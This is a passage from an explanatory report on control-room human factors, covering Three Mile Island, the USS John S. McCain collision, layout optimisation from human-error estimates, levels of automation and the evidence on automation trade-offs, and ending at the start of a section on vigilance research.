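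More than a hundred alarms also went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. In THERP's final table for alarms, the chance of failing to act on a given alarm is 0.0001 if it sounds alone, 0.05 if it is one of ten and 0.25 if it is one of more than forty. Alarm floods also happen outside nuclear plants. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994.

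The operators at Three Mile Island also missed two lights on the front of the panel. The lights showed that two valves were closed. Backup pumps had started, but the closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators, and nobody noticed for eight minutes. A maintenance tag hung over one light, and the commission could not explain why the operators missed the other.

Swain and Guttmann's account of such lamps makes the miss less surprising. By convention, a valve's lamp is red when the valve is open and green when it is closed. The colour does not show whether the valve should be open, so the lamp of a valve in the wrong position does not stand out. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a person scanning a panel, with no particular reason to suspect that lamp, notices it about once in a hundred scans. The valves had probably been closed since a test 42 hours earlier. With one scan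 at the start of each of five shifts, the chance that every shift would miss the lamps is about 95 percent. The estimate can explain the miss, but the accident does not confirm it, because Swain and Guttmann made the estimate afterwards with these lamps in mind. One remedy is to arrange the lamps so that all of them are green when everything is normal, which a few plants did for some systems.

The panel does not explain the operators' most damaging decision, which was to cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing water through the valve. They saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill up. Boring and Gertman attribute the decision to too much emphasis on avoiding a full pressuriser, and to training that left the operators without an understanding of how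 the plant worked as a whole.

The Kemeny commission concluded that inappropriate operator action was the main reason a minor fault at Three Mile Island became a serious accident. It attributed that action to poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room. It also blamed the industry for not learning from earlier incidents. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

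A light showing the valve's true position would probably have led the operators to block the leak within minutes. But the supervisor who eventually suggested closing a second valve behind the stuck one was looking at the same panel. He had just arrived for the next shift and, unlike the operators, had not spent two hours believing that the valve was shut.

Two NRC staff members, Joyce and Lapinsky, argued in 1983 that the panel and the operators' mistaken belief were parts of the same problem. *Migration of Older to New Digital Control Systems* (Kovesdi, Joe and Boring, 2016) quotes their analysis. The information the operators needed was in the room, but "no one could assemble the separate bits of information". To do so, an operator had to know what to look for, walk to several places to collect it, remember the readings while comparing them, and fit them into a mental picture of the plant.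 If that picture was wrong, the operator kept collecting the wrong readings and discounted the ones that didn't fit. Scattered displays therefore make a wrong diagnosis harder to abandon, though they may not cause it.

### USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was approaching the busy Singapore Strait when it turned across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors. The destroyer's crew steered and set the engines from touch screens on a recently installed bridge system.

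The US Navy's own 2017 report describes how the crew lost track of who was steering. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to stay on course while adjusting the ship's speed, so he ordered the crew to leave the steering with the helmsman and give the throttles to a second sailor at the next station. The sailors had to transfer control from one screen to another, and they moved the steering across as well without realising it.

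The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course. When control moved to the next seat, the rudder went to its central position and the ship began to drift left. His controls no longer worked, so he reported that he had lost steering, although the ship could still be steered from there.

The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. A destroyer has two propeller shafts, and the system could link, or "gang", their on-screen throttles so that they moved together. The throttles were not linked at that moment, and the second sailor slowed only the left-hand shaft. The right-hand shaft kept running at its old speed for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left. The collision happened about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

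A pair of metal levers would have made the second mistake much harder, because anyone who pulls one back can see and feel that the other has stayed where it was. The National Transportation Safety Board noted in its 2019 report that the touch screens removed this feedback, and found that the design of the controls had made the crew's errors more likely. It also criticised the backup manual mode the ship was in, because it let one station take over the steering without the other's agreement.

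But the Board gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures, rather than the screens. Several sailors on watch were on temporary assignment from a cruiser, the Antietam, which had a different steering system, and nobody had trained them properly on this one. Other destroyers had sailed with the same consoles without a collision. So, as at Three Mile Island, the layout made a particular error easy, and poor training left the crew unable to recognise it in the few minutes they had.

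In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles and a traditional helm back on its destroyers. In a survey after the collision, crews had most often asked for throttles they could hold. The Board had recommended that these ships stay in a computer-assisted steering mode except in an emergency. The new throttles address the unmatched shafts and the change of mode addresses the accidental transfer of control, but neither does much to help a sailor who has never used the console before.

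### What screens remove and what they add

A digital control room removes much of the trouble that Swain and Guttmann found. The operator can call up information from any part of the plant at a workstation, without walking along a panel or remembering one reading while looking for another. The computer can sort alarms by importance and hide the irrelevant ones. In an NRC study of a plant that had modernised its control room, the new displays reduced the crew's workload and the crew liked them, but the displays also changed how crew members communicated and divided up the work.

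The drawback is that the operator now has to find the right page. Tian, Jiang and Liu, in *Research on HRA methods and application for digital human-system interfaces design*, interviewed operators, instructors and designers at Chinese plants with fully digital controls, where operators choose from hundreds or even thousands of pages.

For the NRC, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002) studied the load that finding pages and arranging them on the screen puts on operators. They call this work "interface management". It leaves operators less attention for the plant, but when they are busy with the plant, they stop looking for new pages and may never see something important.

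A screen also shows the operator only a few pages at a time. A wrong reading on any other page is out of sight, as the Royal Majesty's receiver was in the chart room, whereas someone walking past a panel has a small chance of noticing a wrong lamp. The operator of a screen therefore depends more heavily on the alarms. For this reason, digital control rooms usually have a large overview display on the wall that the whole crew can see, though it can only show what its designers expected to matter.

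There is little good numerical evidence on how these gains and losses balance. The clearest recent figures come from a 2022 test of car drivers by the Swedish magazine Vi Bilägare, which timed them doing four simple tasks, such as changing the radio station, at 110 km/h on an airfield. The four tasks took 10 seconds in a 2005 Volvo with physical buttons, and 44.9 seconds in the slowest of eleven modern cars, most of which relied on touch screens. This was not a controlled experiment, and a driver looking away from the road is in a different position from an operator sitting in front of a plant's displays. But it shows how much time a menu can add to a task that used to take one movement of the hand.

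For industrial control rooms, the best available figures are still the high error rates that Hickling and Bowie collected for work with computer interfaces. Tian and colleagues are more hopeful, and propose three new performance shaping factors for digital control rooms, covering displays, alarms and computerised procedures. For each factor, the analyst checks four conditions, such as whether the operator can reach the right page in three clicks or fewer. The estimated error probability is multiplied by 0.5 if three or four conditions are met, by 1 if two are met, and by 2 if fewer are met.

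Together, the three multipliers reduce THERP's error probability to an eighth for the best digital control room and raise it eightfold for the worst. Tian and colleagues offer no data for these values, and the figure for the best rooms is especially hard to reconcile with Hickling and Bowie's review. Plant designers in China have used the method on several projects, but it is not evidence that screens are safer than panels.

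### What the guidance asks of designers

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every operating plant to review its control room against human-factors guidelines and correct significant deficiencies. Mallory, Fleger and colleagues drew up guidance for these reviews. The plants also had to install a safety parameter display, which was meant to address the problem Joyce and Lapinsky had described by bringing the most important readings together on one screen. Kovesdi and colleagues point out that plants have since added other digital functions to this display, often because there was nowhere else in the control room to put them. As a result, operators can end up having to search the display itself for the readings they need.

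The current NRC guidelines for reviewing control rooms (NUREG-0700) cover dials and switches as well as screens. They have separate chapters on alarms, on-screen controls, computerised procedures, automation, and what operators can still see when part of the system fails. Tian and colleagues summarise the underlying principles: displays should represent the plant accurately, match what users expect, give feedback, tolerate errors, and minimise secondary work such as hunting for a page. Some of the advice is specific, such as filling no more than half of a screen's area.

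Guidelines like these help a reviewer spot a bad screen, but a screen that passes every item may still fail in use. The NRC therefore also reviews a plant's process for designing its control room, using a companion document, NUREG-0711. The review has twelve elements, which include studying past operating experience, analysing the operators' tasks and identifying the human actions that matter most to safety.

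Kovesdi and colleagues turn this into steps for replacing an old digital system in a plant. The designers write down what the new screens must do, build a prototype, have experts review it, and test it with operators, revising it as often as necessary. The crew then has to show in a full-scale simulator that it can run the plant with the new system before anyone installs it in the control room. A test like this on the McCain's bridge, with a transfer of control in heavy traffic, might well have exposed the problem with the throttles.

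For control rooms in other industries, the main international standard is ISO 11064, *Ergonomic design of control centres*. Its seven parts cover general principles, the layout of the room and the workstations, displays, lighting and noise, and evaluation. It calls for designers to start by analysing the tasks and to involve the people who will use the room. They should place people and equipment according to who or what each person needs to see, reach or talk to.

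Both sets of guidance cover what a designer should avoid and how to test the result. They are much less useful for choosing between two reasonable layouts when moving one display closer to the operator pushes another further away.

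## Can a good layout be calculated from error estimates?

Designers can partly settle the choice between two reasonable layouts by counting movements. In link analysis, a common method for arranging controls, an observer records how often a person's eyes, hands or feet move from one item to another. The designer multiplies each count by a rating of how much that movement matters to get a link value. Items with a high link value should be close together.

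Suppose an operator's panel has four equally spaced items in a row: a tank's level gauge, a pump switch, an alarm screen and a telephone. An observer counts the movements between them for an hour, and a supervisor rates their importance from 1 to 3.

| Pair | Movements | Importance | Link value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge and switch | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Gauge and alarm screen | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Switch and alarm screen | 8 | 2 | 16 |
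| Alarm screen and telephone | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Gauge and telephone | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch and telephone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To score an order, the designer multiplies each link value by the number of spaces between the two items and adds up the results. A lower score is better. The best of the 12 possible orders, not counting mirror images, is switch, gauge, alarm screen, telephone, which scores 30 + 20 + 12 + (2 × 16) + (2 × 2) = 98. The worst is gauge, telephone, switch, alarm screen, which scores 162.

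The best order depends on the supervisor's ratings. If the link between the switch and the alarm screen is rated 3 instead of 2, the gauge moves to the end of the panel, and the best order becomes gauge, switch, alarm screen, telephone, which has the lower score by 112 to 114.

The counts are also flawed because they reflect habits that the existing layout has encouraged. On the Royal Majesty, the officers went to the GPS receiver about once an hour. An observer would have recorded a weak link between the receiver and the officer's seat, and the method would have left the receiver in the chart room unless someone had rated it very important. That person would have had to foresee that the receiver might fail without a proper alarm.

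Hanover College's teaching notes, *Analysis of an Existing Job*, recommend placing an item at the edge if it matters little, even if people look at it often. Lin and Wu (2010), in *Improved link analysis method for user interface design*, pointed out that the usual method also ignores how hard an item is to reach from where the operator is. They added this factor and tested the result on a simplified reactor control interface. People finished their tasks faster than on an interface arranged by the usual method.

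### Layout as an optimisation problem

With more items, the designer needs a computer and has to state the problem in three parts. The variables are what can change, such as the position of each console. The constraints are rules that every layout must obey, such as that two consoles can't overlap. The objective function gives each layout a single score, like the 98 above.

The designer also has to choose the form of the objective function. For the control room of a drilling rig, Deng, Wang and Yu (2016), in *Layout Design of Human-Machine Interaction Interface of Cabin*, divided each link by the distance and looked for the layout with the highest total. They also scored layouts higher for arranging items in the order of use and putting important ones near the best spot.

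Trying every layout soon becomes impractical as a team grows. Ten people can sit in a row in 3,628,800 different orders. Wang (2017), in *An Algorithmic Solution to Improve Command Centre Layout*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, to find good orders for a made-up military team of this size.

The algorithm starts with 100 random orders and scores each one by how far apart the people who need to visit each other are. It then builds a new generation of 100 by copying orders from the old one, and the better an order's score, the more likely the algorithm is to copy it. It swaps two people in about one in ten of the copies. If the best order in the new generation is worse than the best in the old one, the old best replaces the worst order in the new generation, so the best score never gets worse. The algorithm repeats this for 50 generations.

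Wang ran the algorithm 100 times, and 33 of the runs found one of the eight best possible orders. At that rate, ten runs have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Each run scored 5,000 orders, about 0.1 percent of the total. The best orders look sensible because they keep each sub-team together, with the supervisor near the middle and the one person who works alone at the end.

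Wang (2021) later used a genetic algorithm to design an operations centre for 68 operators. Even with only 68 places in the room, there would be about 10^96 possible arrangements, too many to check whether the algorithm had found the best one.

### An engine room with 19 devices

These scores measure distance, and a short distance is only a rough sign that errors will be rare. In *Equipment Layout Optimization Based on Human Reliability Analysis of Cabin Environment*, Meng, Sun and Kang (2021) include an estimate of human error in the objective function. They rearranged a ship's 7 by 8.4 metre auxiliary machinery room, where a crew member walks round checking pumps, water treatment units and other equipment.

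Their model has 19 devices, each a rectangle that the algorithm can move or turn by 90 degrees. It adds 390 mm to each device's length and width as working space, keeps the door fixed and ignores pipes. The score has three parts, all of which should be low:

- the estimated probability of human error on an inspection round, with a weight of 0.54
- the imbalance that the devices' weight causes about the ship's centreline, with a weight of 0.30
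- the distances between devices, multiplied by how closely their functions are connected, with a weight of 0.16

Meng and colleagues set the weights by judging the goals in pairs. They treated human reliability as twice as important as balance and three times as important as the connections between devices.

To estimate the error probability, the algorithm needs the length of the inspection round, which it finds with a visibility graph. This graph contains every straight line that joins the door or a device corner to another corner without crossing a device. The shortest route around obstacles follows such lines. A second genetic algorithm then searches for the shortest round trip from the door that visits one corner of every device.

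The error formula combines two older methods of human reliability analysis, HCR (Human Cognitive Reliability) and CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method):

error probability = exp(−[(t / (C × T) − 0.6) / 0.601]^0.9)

Here t is the time allowed, 300 seconds, and T is the time the round takes, adjusted for the crew's experience and stress and for the quality of the equipment's interface. C is a correction for other conditions, such as working space and procedures. Twenty people, including crew members and academics, rated each layout in a questionnaire, and these adjustments are based on their ratings.

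| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions, rated out of 10 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Interface and access, rated out of 10 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Mental stress, rated out of 10 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Correction C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Simulated inspection time | 180 s | 168 s |
| Weight imbalance | 62,601 | 39,155 |
| Reported error probability | 0.029 | 0.003 |

The reported error probability fell by almost 90 percent, but the inspection was only 12 seconds shorter, so most of the improvement comes from the questionnaire ratings. Putting the published inputs into the formula gives 0.032 for the old layout and 0.005 for the new one, which is close to the reported figures but not the same. Changing only the inspection time lowers the result to 0.025, and changing only the ratings lowers it to 0.007.

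Even the 12 seconds may not all be due to the layout. The crew supplied the route through the old room, while the algorithm produced the route through the new one and experts adjusted it. A better route through the old room might also have saved some of that time.

The algorithm could also do little to reduce errors. It kept the ratings fixed during the search, so a new arrangement could lower the error estimate only by shortening the walk. It allowed seven seconds to check each device, a total of 133 seconds in every layout.

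The score itself has a more serious flaw. An error probability can't be higher than 1, but the imbalance is in the tens of thousands, and Meng and colleagues do not explain how they put the two on a common scale. If the algorithm added them as the formula is written, a 1 percent reduction in imbalance would outweigh the difference between an operator who never fails and one who always does. The algorithm would then have mostly been balancing the ship, despite the weight of 0.54 for human reliability.

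In HCR, as in THERP's diagnosis curve, an error is less likely the more time a person has. That is reasonable for a crew member on a five-minute round, but not for a supervisor of automation. The Royal Majesty's officers had so long to notice the fault that HCR would put their chance of missing it at practically zero.

### A control centre for 14 metro lines

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved ergonomic layout design of metro control center*, worked on a much larger room, the control centre for 14 of Shanghai's metro lines. They drew four floor plans and simulated how long staff would take to evacuate and to reach their desks at a change of shift, and the same plan was fastest for both.

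They then used a genetic algorithm to assign 79 posts to desks. Each pair of posts had a closeness rating based on questionnaires and interviews with experts, from 4 for people who work together constantly to −1 for people who should be kept apart. The algorithm searched for the arrangement whose distances best matched these ratings, and it had to keep the three traffic dispatchers for each ordinary line side by side.

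The search algorithm's average score over ten runs was 26,983, compared with 87,983 for a standard software package (lower is better). This shows that it is the better algorithm for this problem, but not that dispatchers make fewer mistakes in the resulting room, because the score measures only how well the seating matches the opinions of the people surveyed.

### Do people make fewer errors in a computed layout?

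As of late 2026, no published study seems to have computed a control-room layout from error estimates and then counted operators' errors in it. The closest study tested a phone app. In *Optimizing E-Train Ticket Interface Layout Using HTA and Link Analysis*, Tan and Hung (2025) redesigned the electronic ticket that China Railway passengers use by moving strongly linked items next to each other. The average time to complete the tasks was 155 seconds for 32 students using the old version and 125 seconds for another 32 using the new one, and average errors fell from 8.25 to 6.91.

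The difference in time is clear, but the difference in errors narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Tan and Hung also used colour to divide the screen into sections, so the new arrangement may not fully explain either result.

Other studies judged computed layouts by measures other than errors. Wang, Romero Davila and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding GUI Design in Computational Psychology*, had a program generate screen layouts from rules about alignment, grouping and colour, and users rated them above random layouts and ones from simpler rules. *Correlation Between Error Factors, Visual Perception, and Interface Layout* computed a layout for the safety injection panel of a nuclear plant, starting from the causes of operators' errors, which is close to what Meng and colleagues attempted. The computed layout scored 23 percent better on the study's own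 index of how well the panel communicates visually.

*ATIM* (2026) describes a model that predicts how long an operator in a digital control room will take to act, given features such as how much a target stands out and how far apart successive controls are. The model is meant for comparing designs before anyone tests them with people, which is a sensible use, but a layout that lets operators act faster isn't necessarily safer.

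There is some evidence about the errors a better calculation would need to predict. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 events reported at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025 and found interface problems in about 43 percent. In their simulator tests, confusion over meaning caused 27 percent of the errors they traced to the interface. Moving items closer together would not necessarily prevent such errors, and might even put two confusing labels side by side.

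Testing the engine-room prediction should be feasible. If the true error probabilities are 0.029 and 0.003, about 400 inspection rounds in each layout would probably be enough to detect the difference. At six rounds a day, that is a little over two months per layout. Confirming the smaller gain that Swain and Guttmann estimated for grouping switches would take about 8,000 selections on each panel.

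## Which tasks should be given to the machine?

Meng and colleagues rearranged the equipment in an engine room but did not change the crew's job. A designer can also change the job by giving part of it to a machine. Engineers have looked for a rule for deciding which parts to hand over since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on improving air navigation.

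### Fitts's list

The report contains 11 statements about whether people or machines are better at particular tasks. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast or forceful movement, repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculation, and doing many things at once. The obvious rule is to give each task to whichever does it better.

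Researchers have criticised the Fitts list for decades and still cite it. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) argue that it amounts to a theory of function allocation. Parts of it have aged, though. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (De Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports a survey of about 3,200 people in 103 countries. Respondents thought machines had overtaken people at detection, perception and long-term memory, which left people with improvisation, induction and judgement. The survey recorded opinions rather than performance and is now more than ten years old.

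To use the list on a real system, a designer needs to know how well people and machines do each task under that system's conditions. The engineer Harold Price wrote in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), who study automation in nuclear control rooms, think he was right, as they write in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The list also treats tasks as separable, but someone who keeps only the judgement may still need what they used to learn by doing the other tasks.

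### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list gives a whole task to either the person or the machine. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described a scale of ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Its usual form is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
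|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it is programmed to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

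The scale covers only the decision, but a task also involves gathering information and carrying out the action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage.

A ship with dynamic positioning has automation at all four. It holds its position and heading with its thrusters alone, for example while drilling or taking on oil at sea. Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation in the Design*, describe how it works:

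- **Acquiring information:** Wind sensors, motion sensors and position references, such as satellite receivers, send readings to the computer.
- **Analysing it:** A filter removes noise and wave motion and estimates where the ship is, which way it is pointing and how fast it is moving. The computer can also reject a sensor whose readings look unreliable.
- **Deciding:** The computer compares the estimate with the position the operator has set, calculates the total force needed and divides it among the thrusters.
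- **Acting:** Electric drives run each thruster at the required speed and in the required direction.

The operator can take over part of this. In joystick mode, the operator sets the total force and the computer divides it among the thrusters. With the levers, the operator controls each thruster directly. In normal use, the computer acts and informs the operator, which is level 7 in the table above.

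Researchers combine levels and stages into a degree of automation. The degree rises if the machine works at a higher level within a stage, or takes on a later stage or more stages. This gives only a rough ranking, which doesn't determine whether a machine that does all the analysis but makes no decisions is more automated than one that does little analysis and makes a few decisions.

Real equipment is often even harder to rank. Jamieson and Skraaning describe airlines that wrote levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in ways that don't form a ladder. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they tried to rank six nuclear simulator scenarios by how much the automation did. They counted the automatic devices involved and measured how long each was active, but found that they could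 justify almost any ranking by changing the formula.

### The trade-off

The main claim about degree of automation (DOA) is that a higher degree improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues.

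The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions from least to most automated and ranked the results, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
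|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The most consistent result is the benefit of more automation in routine work, which appeared in 12 of the 16 experiments and reversed in only one. The drawbacks are less consistent. With more automation, performance after a breakdown was worse in five of nine experiments, and situation awareness fell in five of eleven and rose in two. Because the method uses ranks, it can't show how large these effects were.

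Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most where the machine began to choose the action. Six of the experiments compared a version that only helped people understand the situation with one that also chose or recommended what to do. In these, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A plausible reason is that people who choose their own actions have to keep track of what is going on.

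That figure is weaker than it looks because only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, one reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) and the other in an earlier study. Caution at the boundary between understanding and choosing is reasonable, but the evidence for that boundary comes from one research group.

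Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots who found and attacked targets by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots with partial automation responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots with full automation. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people were slower to deal with a missed conflict when the automation normally resolved conflicts by itself.

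### Do professionals show the same loss?

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. One found that more automation helped airline pilots with routine work, and another found that it made no significant difference to air traffic controllers on any measure. The other two used military personnel and found no loss of situation awareness, but one had six participants and the other had three per condition, too few to detect any but the largest effects.

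Jamieson and Skraaning also re-examined four experiments in full-scale nuclear simulators. One was the attempt to rank scenarios. In another, from 2009, the automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in only when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

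The remaining two, from 2002, tested software that carries out operating procedures. In a simulator run by the French utility EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software.

The strongest challenge to the trade-off is an experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning published separately as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of licensed operators tested a reactor's pressure relief system at four degrees of automation. During each test a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and the crew had to close another valve behind it. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve dangerous again. Crews with more automation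 performed no worse, and their measured situation awareness was better.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test, because the software kept working when the valve failed, and working software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They argued that a test of the trade-off should have the software itself stop or recommend a wrong step.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that in many real accidents the automation works as designed but receives bad data, or hides a fault in the equipment it controls. The Royal Majesty's autopilot, for example, steered accurately towards the wrong place. But in their own scenario the software could not go on to the next step until the valve had closed, so the fault interrupted the procedure, whereas nothing interrupted the Royal Majesty's voyage for 34 hours.

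The result on situation awareness is also doubtful. After each scenario, the crews rated on a questionnaire how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably chose the questionnaire to avoid interrupting the crews, but it doesn't measure what the crews knew when the valve failed.

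Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or task performance, so this objection is now much weaker. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as the automation increased. That supports the trade-off, but they may just have disliked unfamiliar software.

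The crews may have coped because of their expertise. A licensed operator knows what the plant should be doing and has written procedures to follow, whereas a student learned the task that morning. Or they may have coped because of the task, since a crew working through a checklist has natural points at which to stop and look, unlike someone supervising continuous steering alongside other work.

Neither side's experiments reproduced the rarity of real failures. Every crew faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the second one would hardly have surprised them. The experiments with students also usually had several failures in one session, whereas someone supervising equipment in service may wait years for one.

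Accident records do include rare failures and experienced operators. In a 2019 list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58 percent involved a loss of situation awareness or a crew that was out of the loop. But the list leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident, so it can't show whether less automation would have been safer. The trade-off is well supported for simple tasks done by beginners, but Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question for professional crews.

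### What is left for the ship's operator

Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing it. Like the officers of the Royal Majesty, the operator of a ship with dynamic positioning supervises instead of steering. The operator has to work out why the computer has done something and when to overrule it.

Hogenboom and colleagues checked the division of tasks on these ships against the updated Fitts list. They read the most common manufacturer's manual, watched simulator sessions and interviewed four people with at least 15 years' experience. The division looked sensible because the computer holds position, which takes speed, repetition and calculation, and the operator handles diagnosis and decisions about recovery, which need judgement and improvisation.

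The operator has to use that judgement under difficult conditions. On drilling or oil-loading ships, the operator often has 30 to 60 seconds to notice a loss of position, understand it and act before the ship hits something or damages the well. When a ship is working very close to a platform, it can be a few seconds. The computer has usually been compensating for the problem until then, which hides the early signs. If it has rejected a sensor, the operator may have to click through several screens to find out. Hogenboom and colleagues repeat a description of the work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", and the operator has often been watching for six hours, sometimes twelve, when the problem appears.

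Operators get little practice at handling a loss of position because the system is reliable. From 1993 to 2009, ships with the two more demanding classes of equipment lost position about 2.9 times in every 100,000 hours of use. At that rate, an operator who keeps watch for 12 hours a day on half the days of the year would see one loss about every 16 years on average. Companies often train operators for these losses through discussions around a table instead of practice in a simulator.

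Hogenboom and colleagues then estimated the chance that the operator fails to prevent or recover from a loss of position. They used Petro-HRA, a version of SPAR-H for the oil industry, with a starting value of 0.01. Their most pessimistic multipliers were 50 for lack of time, 25 for stress from the threat to life, 15 for training, 50 for the interface and 10 for attitudes to safety under cost pressure. Good teamwork had a multiplier of 0.5. The product is 46,875, which they treated as a probability of 1, meaning nobody should count on the operator as a safeguard.

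This is not very useful as a measurement. Hogenboom and colleagues' more lenient multipliers for time, stress and training still give 625, so the method gives certain failure either way and can't be used to distinguish a hard operation from an easier one. In practice, some operators do recover their ships. The analysis also covers the whole industry rather than a particular ship, and they present it as mainly qualitative.

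It is more useful for showing where the difficulty comes from. Three of the large multipliers come from automation, though cost pressure does not. Time is short because the computer stays in control until it reaches its limits, operators get little experience because it seldom fails, and the screens are hard to follow because much of what it does is hidden from the operator. A list that compares people and machines task by task would not show these causes.

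No operator could hold a ship in position so precisely for so long, so going back to manual control is not a solution. Hogenboom and colleagues recommend clearer displays that show the operating limits, the state of the system and how the risk is developing. They also want more realistic training, ideally in simulators. Where the operator would have only seconds to react, they recommend either not doing the operation or automating the emergency response as well.

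### Choosing function by function

The functions of the dynamic positioning system do not all need the same degree of automation. Dividing the force among the thrusters is a well-defined calculation that the computer repeats continuously, so there is little reason to involve a person at any stage. There is more reason to involve a person in choosing which sensor to trust, because two sensors can disagree for a reason that no designer foresaw.

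When a sensor seems doubtful, the computer could warn the operator and leave the decision to them, or reject the sensor itself and tell them afterwards. The better option depends on how often the computer is wrong. Suppose an operator who gets a warning makes the wrong choice in 0.5 percent of cases when the computer is right and in 30 percent when it is wrong. Suppose also that when the computer acts alone, the operator misses 70 percent of its errors. These rates are invented, but they follow the pattern of the trade-off.

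| How often the computer is wrong | Wrong choices if it only warns | Wrong choices if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07% |

Letting the computer act alone and leaving the decision with the operator are equally good when the computer is wrong about one time in 80. If it is wrong less often, leaving the decision with the operator adds more errors than it prevents. But if a computer error that gets through does ten times as much damage as an operator's slip, the computer should act alone only if it is wrong less than about one time in 800.

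Keeping a person involved in the decision suits functions that fail fairly often or do great harm when they fail, provided that the person has time to decide. It suits nearly perfect functions much less well, and the person may do harm by intervening. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on automation, describes a laboratory experiment in which the machine was far better than the people working with it. Those people felt that they were contributing too little and intervened more often than they needed to.

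A designer who automates a decision can still show it to the operator. NASA teaches the trade-off in a course on automation and recommends transparency, meaning displays that help the operator follow what the automation is doing. If the automation rejects a sensor, for example, the main screen could show a message with both readings side by side and the time of the change, so that the operator does not have to search for this information.

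## How well can a person watch a machine that seldom fails?

A message about a rejected sensor helps only if the operator is still watching the screen when it appears. How long people can keep watching became a practical problem in the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why.

### Mackworth's clock

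Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar shift. Mackworth built a test that imitated a radar sweep. For two hours, a 6-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in small steps, about one a second. The only change was a jump of twice the usual distance, about 12 times in each half-hour, and the observer had to press a key each time.

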